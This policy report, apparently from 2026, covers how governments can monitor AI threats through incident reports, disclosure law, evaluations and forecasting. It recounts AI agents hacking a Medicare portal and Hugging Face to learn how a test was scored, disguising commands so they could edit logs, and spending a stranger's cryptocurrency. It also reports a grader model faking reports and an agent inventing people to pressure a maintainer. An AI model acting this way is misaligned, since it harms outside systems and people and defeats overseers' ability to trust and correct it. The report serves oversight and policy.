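Incident reports record what AI systems do in ordinary use, including behaviour that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure in a model that the company was using internally. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests based on them.

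A threat-monitoring unit can find incident reports in public collections, read what developers publish about their own systems, or receive reports that the law requires.

### Collections built from news and social media

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automatically collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then identifies events that involve AI and sorts them by country, sector, severity and type of harm. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so.

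The OECD monitor's "hazard" category is broad. Its entry *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) describes how researchers discovered that flawed training data can make a model behave harmfully, and found ways to reverse it. This was arguably good news, but the monitor listed it because the article discussed a risk of harm. A chart of total hazards therefore includes the discovery of a remedy.

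The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Its first large batch came from a list of links and from Google searches using keywords drawn from those links. A research assistant read the relevant results on the first three pages. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known to have happened in the industry.

Both collections depend heavily on what journalists cover. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead searched social media for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that tests can produce scheming that would never occur in real use, and that tests can't detect a loss of control as it happens. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the researchers found 698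 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about one incident per 260 transcripts, but the rate in ordinary use must be far lower, because people are more likely to share strange conversations.

Public reports can reach a government quickly. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, used the case in public advice and linked it to its existing guidance on AI agents (ASD, 2026). By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded internally that one of the company's agents had broken into a government health portal in Australia, but the Australian government didn't hear about the break-in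 for another month.

### What developers choose to report

Developers can see misuse that journalists can't, because they hold their customers' conversations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. For a threat-monitoring unit, this was better evidence than any benchmark, because real attackers had chosen real targets. But Anthropic published the report two months after it detected the campaign in mid-September, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details that would help others look for the same attackers. Developers also can't report this kind of misuse when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no company keeps logs of it.

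Reports of misbehaviour by a company's own agents are newer. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees acknowledged they had known for weeks. The company then wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports.

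A month later, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most occurred in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish its task, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

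In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. This complicates incident reporting in general, because companies have far too many records for people to read and use models to search them.

### Three incidents and how they became known

The Australian portal belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails tabled in the Australian parliament.

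OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of old runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public in a speech to the United Nations. According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), he also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

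The prime minister's office heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI doesn't seem to have known about it for up to 54 of those days. The company then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took another nine to tell the prime minister's office. These delays need different remedies. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened the first, and a stricter reporting law would mostly have shortened the second. A staffed contact point for AI incidents, which any government could set up cheaply, would have dealt with the third.

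Hugging Face, the website from which CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, recounts that a joint statement by Hugging Face and OpenAI on 21 July attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it.

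The first accounts also got the scale wrong. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure of roughly 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. OpenAI had been running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

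METR's investigation was brief, and OpenAI set its scope. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They did not examine OpenAI's earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands. The disguises were small, but they meant the agents could edit the logs, which are the main evidence in any investigation like this.

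METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

AISI disclosed its own incident much faster. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the staff running the test found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, told the project's host, GitHub, and published its account on 4 August. The behaviour had still gone on for three days because AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the agents as they worked.

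### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
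|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
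| RAISE Act | Nearly the same list | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
| EU AI Act and code | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and national authorities | Nothing automatically |

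SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries may prove more useful than incident reports. The office can share incident reports with the federal government, but a British unit has no automatic right to the reports or the summaries.

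The incidents of 2026 fit these triggers badly. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, and the agent got past Australia's controls, not OpenAI's, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report. The Hugging Face case comes closer to the triggers because agents disguised their commands. But a company would first have to decide that this showed materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has a strong incentive to decide otherwise. The EU's five-day deadline seems to fit a hacked server, though lawyers could dispute whether it applies to an unreleased research model that attacks a computer in Australia. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that a dormant site filled with agents' posts fits none of the European categories cleanly.

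Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also fall below SB 53's compute threshold, so an incident involving one of them might not count, however serious it was.

All these deadlines run from when the company knows about the incident, or decides that it has one. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. The limit would not have shortened the weeks before the five days began, and a company that never searches its old records won't find incidents there to report. Vague triggers add further delay, because staff have to argue about whether an event qualifies before anyone feels obliged to pass it on. It would help to require a short early notice of any unauthorised action against an outside system, harmful or not, and leave the classification for later.

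### A connection to a server in China

Many reports contain too little detail to classify. On 17 November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, about cyber threats. They mentioned a security test by researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, who reported that a Qwen model, made by Alibaba, had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The senators added that this does not establish deliberate malicious behaviour (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

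They are right to be careful, because there are several innocent explanations. A model can only write a command for the surrounding software to carry out, so the software may have been responsible. Chinese programmers also often download tools from servers in China because foreign ones are slow for them, and a model trained on their code could easily reproduce the habit. The test material may also have contained an instruction to connect. The alarming explanations are that Alibaba trained the model to send data back to the company, or that somebody else tampered with that copy of the model.

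An investigator would start with the log, which should show the exact command, who controls the server, and whether the model was trying to fetch or send something. A request for a common software package would be fairly innocent, but an attempt to send out a confidential document the user had supplied would not. Next, the investigator would check that the model file matched Alibaba's official release, then run the same task many times, swapping one part at a time. If other companies' models make the same connection with the same software, the software is the likely cause. If only Qwen does it, and does it with several different programs, the model is more suspect.

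Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% probability that Alibaba planted such behaviour, and thinks that planted behaviour would show up in half of tests like Cohere's, while harmless causes would produce similar behaviour in one test in 20. The report then raises the probability to about 9%. If the log shows an attempt to send out a private document, which the analyst considers 20 times as likely if the behaviour was planted, the probability rises to 67%. If the log instead shows a download of public software, which is ten times as likely if the cause was harmless, the probability falls back to 1%.

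The calculation assumes that Cohere ran a single test. If it ran 100 and reported only one odd result, harmless causes alone would have produced about five such results, so the number of tests matters as much as the log. Cohere also competes with Alibaba, which is a reason for another organization to repeat the work. CAISSI could do that without Alibaba's help if the model is open-weight, as many Qwen models are.

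If an unaltered copy of the model, run with different software, repeatedly tried to send private data to a server that Alibaba controls, that would be nearly conclusive evidence against the company. No test could fully clear Alibaba, because hidden behaviour may appear only in response to a trigger that nobody has tried. In either case, the most useful precaution an agency can take is to block every outside connection it hasn't approved, whether the model it runs is Chinese or American.

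### What a rising count means

The incidents in *Scheming in the wild* rose 4.9-fold over the collection period. It would be natural to conclude that models had become much worse behaved, but a count of reports depends on other things too:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share that people notice × share that they publish

If use doubled, the share of incidents people noticed rose 1.5-fold, and the share of those they published rose 1.6-fold, reports would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how the models behaved. These multipliers are invented, but none is outlandish for a period in which many people were trying agents for the first time. To rule this out, a unit would need usage figures, which companies have but mostly don't publish.

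OpenAI's count of 19 cases also depends on how much the company monitors. It has extended monitoring to all its evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic, so it should now find more incidents even if its models improve. The number of reports rose from six in mid-September to 19 by mid-October, so a chart of publication dates suggests an autumn surge, although the incidents themselves peaked in May and June.

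Rates are hardly easier to compare than counts, because the tests differ. According to IST, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. AISI's ten runs out of 122 give a rate about 1,900 times as high. But all of AISI's runs were attempts at one difficult challenge, which errors in the instructions sometimes made look impossible, while Anthropic's figure covers a much wider mix of tests.

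A single event can be counted in several ways. AISI's incident can be counted as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and the institute warns that the 19 "were not separate incidents". IST's commentary, published two days later, counted 17. A database can also count one event twice if reports give different dates or leave out names. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the Medicare breach to 18 June, but Information Age dates it to the early morning of 19 June, presumably because of the time difference. OpenAI's report does not name the government website in its hospital-bed case, so outsiders can't be sure whether another source has already described the same break-in.

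News coverage also distorts incident data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If stories about AI cyber attacks rose from 100 a month to 150 while all AI incident stories rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the share about cyber attacks would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the number of those stories had grown by half.

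Disclosure habits probably explain some of the apparent differences between companies. IST noticed that all the incidents it examined involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked whether those companies had crossed a capability threshold. They may have, but The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A ranking based on published incidents would favour companies that disclose little over those that look hardest for incidents and publish the most.

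### Do small incidents warn of large ones?

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learns from near misses. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that licenses them. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake promptly also get some protection from penalties.

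The wiki incident looks uncomfortably like the United flight. Nolan notes that the wiki incident closely paralleled the events that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers and potential victims hadn't heard about it, so they couldn't prepare. Publication might still not have prevented the attack, because a report only helps if someone acts on it. METR has therefore urged companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, much as air accident investigators do.

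Near misses are informative when they have the same causes as disasters. IST found disabled safety filters, no real-time monitoring, and some route to the internet in all the incidents it reviewed. Those conditions would also make a more capable model harder to stop, so a unit can usefully track how common they are.

Predicting the number of disasters from the number of near misses is much harder. The expected number of catastrophes is *N* × *q*, where *N* is the number of near misses and *q* is the chance that one of them escalates. In aviation *q* changes slowly, because aircraft and pilots are much the same from year to year, but with AI it may change with every model. If better training halves *N* while greater capability makes *q* five times as large, the expected number of catastrophes is two and a half times as large, even though fewer incidents are reported. A person stopped AISI's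 agent by refusing to approve its code, and a more persuasive agent might have obtained that approval.

Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller incidents. An engineered virus that spreads between people either starts an epidemic or doesn't, and a year without minor epidemics is little evidence about the chance of a major one. Incident reports would be even less useful for detecting a model that deliberately hid its intentions until it could succeed, because it would produce fewer incidents as it became more capable, just as a well-behaved model would.

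That argument has limits, because people who plan an attack often leave traces first. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, and in June 1994 it released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police misread this smaller attack and concentrated on an innocent local man. Nine months later, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

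For biological threats, a unit should look for failed attempts and preparation as well as small outbreaks. The most relevant evidence is likely to be in developers' misuse reports and police files, such as a record that a company banned a customer for persistent questions about a pathogen or that a laboratory supplier refused a strange order. Most of these cases will be harmless. Few will appear in any public database, so a unit that wants to see them has to arrange access with the companies and the police in advance.

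## Unreleased models and how much warning public ones give

How much warning public evidence gives depends on two delays. The open-model lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose parameters their developers keep private. This lag gives a threat-monitoring unit time to prepare, because tests of a closed model today show what anyone with the hardware may be able to do in a few months, beyond any company's control. The release delay is the time between an ability first appearing inside a company and reaching the public. It reduces the unit's warning, because a dangerous ability can exist for months before outsiders can test for it.

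### How far open models trail

Testers measure the open-model lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. CAISI and AISI have done this for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026 and GLM-5.2 from June:

| Open model | Tests | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
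| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated company network | None (did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
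| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore between two months and more than seven months behind, depending on the test. Some of the difference arises because the tests cover different subjects. In CAISI's results, the model beat Opus 4.6 on a mathematics competition, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on security puzzles, 32% to 46%. A developer that picks its own benchmarks can easily end up with more of those that favor its model. CAISI chose its suite before it saw any results and included private tasks, so its overall estimate of eight months is more believable.

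Open models seem closer to the frontier on short tasks that need one skill than on long attacks that need planning. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or persistence. Four months is probably the better figure for a unit worried about criminals who use a model to help with individual steps, while seven months or more seems closer for attacks that a model carries out alone.

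AISI puts the lag on cyber at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, since both ranges come from the same institute and the same kind of test, but the newer range is based on only two models.

Projecting the lag forward is risky. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model would match them between August and November. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, AISI thought in June that such a model could arrive soon. But AISI also warned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3, the strongest open model it tested in July, was still far behind. If a single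 frontier release made six months' worth of progress and open models kept to their old pace, a four-month lag would grow to ten months.

Open models might also catch up faster than their developers' own research would allow. US officials have alleged that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If so, those companies could develop comparable systems at lower cost, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

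### What a shorter lag means for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. For example, a hospital group that needs six months to replace its vulnerable equipment would finish four months early if the lag were ten months, but would be exposed for two months if the lag were four. Both outcomes depend on the group hearing about the danger on the first day and having access to the closed model, or at least to fixes from someone who does.

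The open version may then be much cheaper for attackers. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The saving with GLM-5.2 was smaller, at $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and these comparisons cover easy tasks. Still, a unit that tracks only when an ability reaches open weights could underestimate how many people will be able to afford it.

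### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. According to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a closed network of partners access to the model so that defenders would have a head start.

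Anthropic must have known about the ability before 7 April, but it is hard to establish how long before. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) dates the discovery only to the spring. Bessent called in the largest banks on the day of the announcement, so officials either had some notice or reacted very quickly. Some outsiders also had a hint, because Fortune had revealed the model's existence after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database (Value the Markets, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*). A careful horizon scanner would have caught that story, but horizon-scanning units cannot rely on such leaks.

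In March, a unit with only public evidence could have foreseen the direction of progress, because AISI's trends report had already described rapid growth in cyber ability. The size of the jump was much harder to foresee. Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks up to 15 months earlier than even AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implied. Testing Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, would also have given too low an estimate, since it solved 46% of CAISI's security puzzles and Mythos Preview later solved 66%.

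Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview probably gave defenders a head start of only weeks on some skills, because GPT-5.5 also appeared in April and OpenAI released it to the public. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much worse at building working exploits. When one company holds back a model, the time gained depends largely on how far behind its nearest competitor is.

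On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. According to Hersman, Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak, one that works on only a few kinds of request. A jailbreak was to be expected, since AISI had already found much broader ones in every system it had tested. Outsiders could look for more jailbreaks in Fable 5 themselves, but they could not have predicted the government's response, because there was no standard process for deciding how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. Hersman calls what followed a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

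Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. If Project Glasswing's partners also lost access, which seems likely, defenders had 18 fewer days to prepare.

### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that secures bank logins, messages and software updates. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's codes.

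Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government, but they are keeping the methods and the exact discovery dates secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the NSA. The centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long the governments knew before warning everyone else.

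Some public signs had appeared months earlier. In July, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and AES, a very widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version, so anyone could check it by running the code, while the AES result was a subtler speed-up that took expert effort to verify. AI models were also solving famous open problems in mathematics, and in December the agencies themselves said this had "real implications" for cryptography.

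From this, a unit could reasonably have warned in August that AI might soon find weaknesses in codes people rely on, but it would have had trouble saying which ones. HAWK is built on lattices, the same broad family of mathematics as the main post-quantum standards, and on 30 November Anthropic published further theoretical results on lattices. The undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards. A unit that read only the public papers might have become more worried about the new codes and wrongly advised people to keep the old ones for longer.

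Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek that he was "fairly surprised" to see the warning, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

The agencies did not name the affected methods, so people started guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. If they are right, a competent foreign intelligence service could work out the answer despite the secrecy, but most system administrators could not. If they are wrong, administrators may now be replacing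 the wrong methods. In either case, the technical details of the attack, which an attacker would need most, are still secret.

The announcement also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages in which Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Many had just read about Anthropic's lattice results and confused them with the announcement. Soghoian worries that people will panic and rush to replace the old codes, which would cost more than a planned replacement and could take down important systems.

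There is a good argument for moving quickly anyway. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Some secrets will leak if the years they must last plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until a practical attack. Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes two, and an attack arrives in five. Files sent today will be readable for the last five years in which they matter, and files sent just before the replacement is finished will be readable for seven, so a warning five years before the attack is already too late for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

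### Models that may never come out

In November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, but it gives no test scores that a unit could use. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reports of extraordinary secret models could help them do that, although doubts about their ability to control the models presumably wouldn't. The cryptography disclosure, eight days later, makes the report's central claim easier to believe, since both companies confirmed that unreleased models had found something serious.

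Public tests can also miss abilities in released models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cyber ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber capabilities. A unit testing the ordinary version would have been testing a less capable version of Astra.

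### A worked timeline

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a company's internal model in month 0. The company releases the model in month 4, and an open-weight model matches it in month 10. For the table, also assume that a government tester with early access gets the model 30 days before release, and that every government test takes two weeks. An outside evaluator publishes its results six weeks after release. Criminals start misusing the model a month after release, and the company reports this two months later.

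| Source | First registers the ability | Lead time before open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Month 0 | 10 months |
| Government test before release | Month 3.5 | 6.5 months |
| Government test of the public model | Month 4.5 | 5.5 months |
| Outside evaluator's report | Month 5.5 | 4.5 months |
| Company's report of misuse | Month 7 | 3 months |
| Government test of the open model | Month 10.5 | None |

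The table omits published research and commercial data because they have no fixed date. A paper or a new data centre might point to the ability well before month 0, but it wouldn't show that the ability already existed.

If defenders need six months, only the test before release gives the government enough time. A test of the public model would also give enough time if the lag were ten months, as in parts of 2025, because it would leave 9.5 months, but with a lag of four months it would leave only 3.5.

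The warning time is different for other threats. Criminals who can get past the company's safeguards can misuse the model as soon as it goes on sale in month 4, so even the test before release gives only two weeks' notice. For loss of control inside the company, the danger begins in month 0, before any government source gives warning. This has already happened on a small scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that models in internal testing broke into outside companies' systems in July.

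The timeline also assumes that the six months start when the model is released. That makes sense if open developers catch up by distilling the public model, because a later release then delays the open version too, and a test of the public model still gives 5.5 months' warning. But open developers might reach the same ability through their own research in month 10, whatever the company does. If the company released its model in month 8, a test would then give only 1.5 months' warning. If it waited until month 12, the open version would come out first and the public would get no warning. Holding back a dangerous model may still be the right decision, but the company then needs to tell someone what it has found.

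### How governments try to see further

Developers have agreed to let CAISI and AISI test models before launch or with some safeguards switched off. The NSA has also taken a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, so outsiders can't tell which developers' models the programme doesn't cover.

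On 29 September, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with the White House on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

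After the June takedown, which Hersman describes as seemingly punitive, a company might reasonably stop giving the government early access because it fears a worrying test result would get its product banned. Hersman proposes a permanent centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share such results, with a rule against using them to punish the company that supplied them. Companies would probably report more under that rule, but it would have to be narrow. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the consequences of a reckless release by reporting the problem first.

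The time allowed for testing is also short. AISI needed four days to find that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a difficult network, but even the 30 days allowed under the June executive order would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Early access is therefore much more useful for cyber threats than for biological ones.

Secrecy makes the biological problem worse. A company that finds its model can help with a weapon may break export-control law by sending the details to the wrong person, and Hersman notes that staying silent can therefore be safer. Few people at the companies have security clearances, and clearing more people is slow. Most allied governments have even less access.

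Sending these findings to the NSA also poses a difficulty, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, and in this case it issued a warning. But an agency that benefits from a weakness has a reason to delay disclosing it, so a civilian body should probably receive the same reports.

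None of these arrangements covers Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese company that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to tell the NSA. If the open-weight developer in the timeline is Chinese and tested its model internally for two months before publishing the parameters in month 10, it had the ability in month 8, and the Chinese government could have had it then. A Western unit that planned on having ten months would have only eight.

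## Combining the evidence into a warning

In one week, a threat-monitoring unit might receive an alarming test score, reassuring results from a laboratory trial and three incident reports. A minister will want to know how likely the threat is and what to do about it. Forecasters try to estimate the likelihood as a probability. Others can check that estimate later, and the unit can weigh it against the downsides of acting.

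### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest method is an expert survey, in which researchers ask many specialists the same question and report the median answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual problems. The wording can change the answer, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and a number in the question can bias answers towards it. It is also hard to tell whether experts change their forecasts because they have learned something. AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a 2018 paper and 2047 in a 2023 survey. They may have been responding to better models, but forecasters have also long tended to place the event 15 to 25 years away, and 2047 was 24 years away in 2023.

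In a forecasting tournament, organisers write questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, then score each participant's forecasts. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

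In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay £1 if an event happens. A price of 30p implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone with a better estimate can make money by correcting the price. This works badly for rare and distant disasters. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe within ten years trades at 3p and you know the real chance is 1%. Betting against it costs 97p and will almost certainly return £1 in ten years, a gain of about 0.3% a year. A savings account pays more, so the price stays wrong. Traders who think a catastrophe is likelier than the price implies also have little reason to bet, because they may not be alive to collect if they are right. Alexander also complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that markets cover only a few questions of general interest and that people exploit the fine print about what counts.

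Trend extrapolation means fitting a line to past measurements, such as METR's time horizons, and extending it, which an analyst can do without experts or traders. The method is cheap and surprisingly hard to outperform, but it can't predict a change in the trend.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Participants forecast short-run outcomes and the risk of disaster by 2100, and could earn rewards for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

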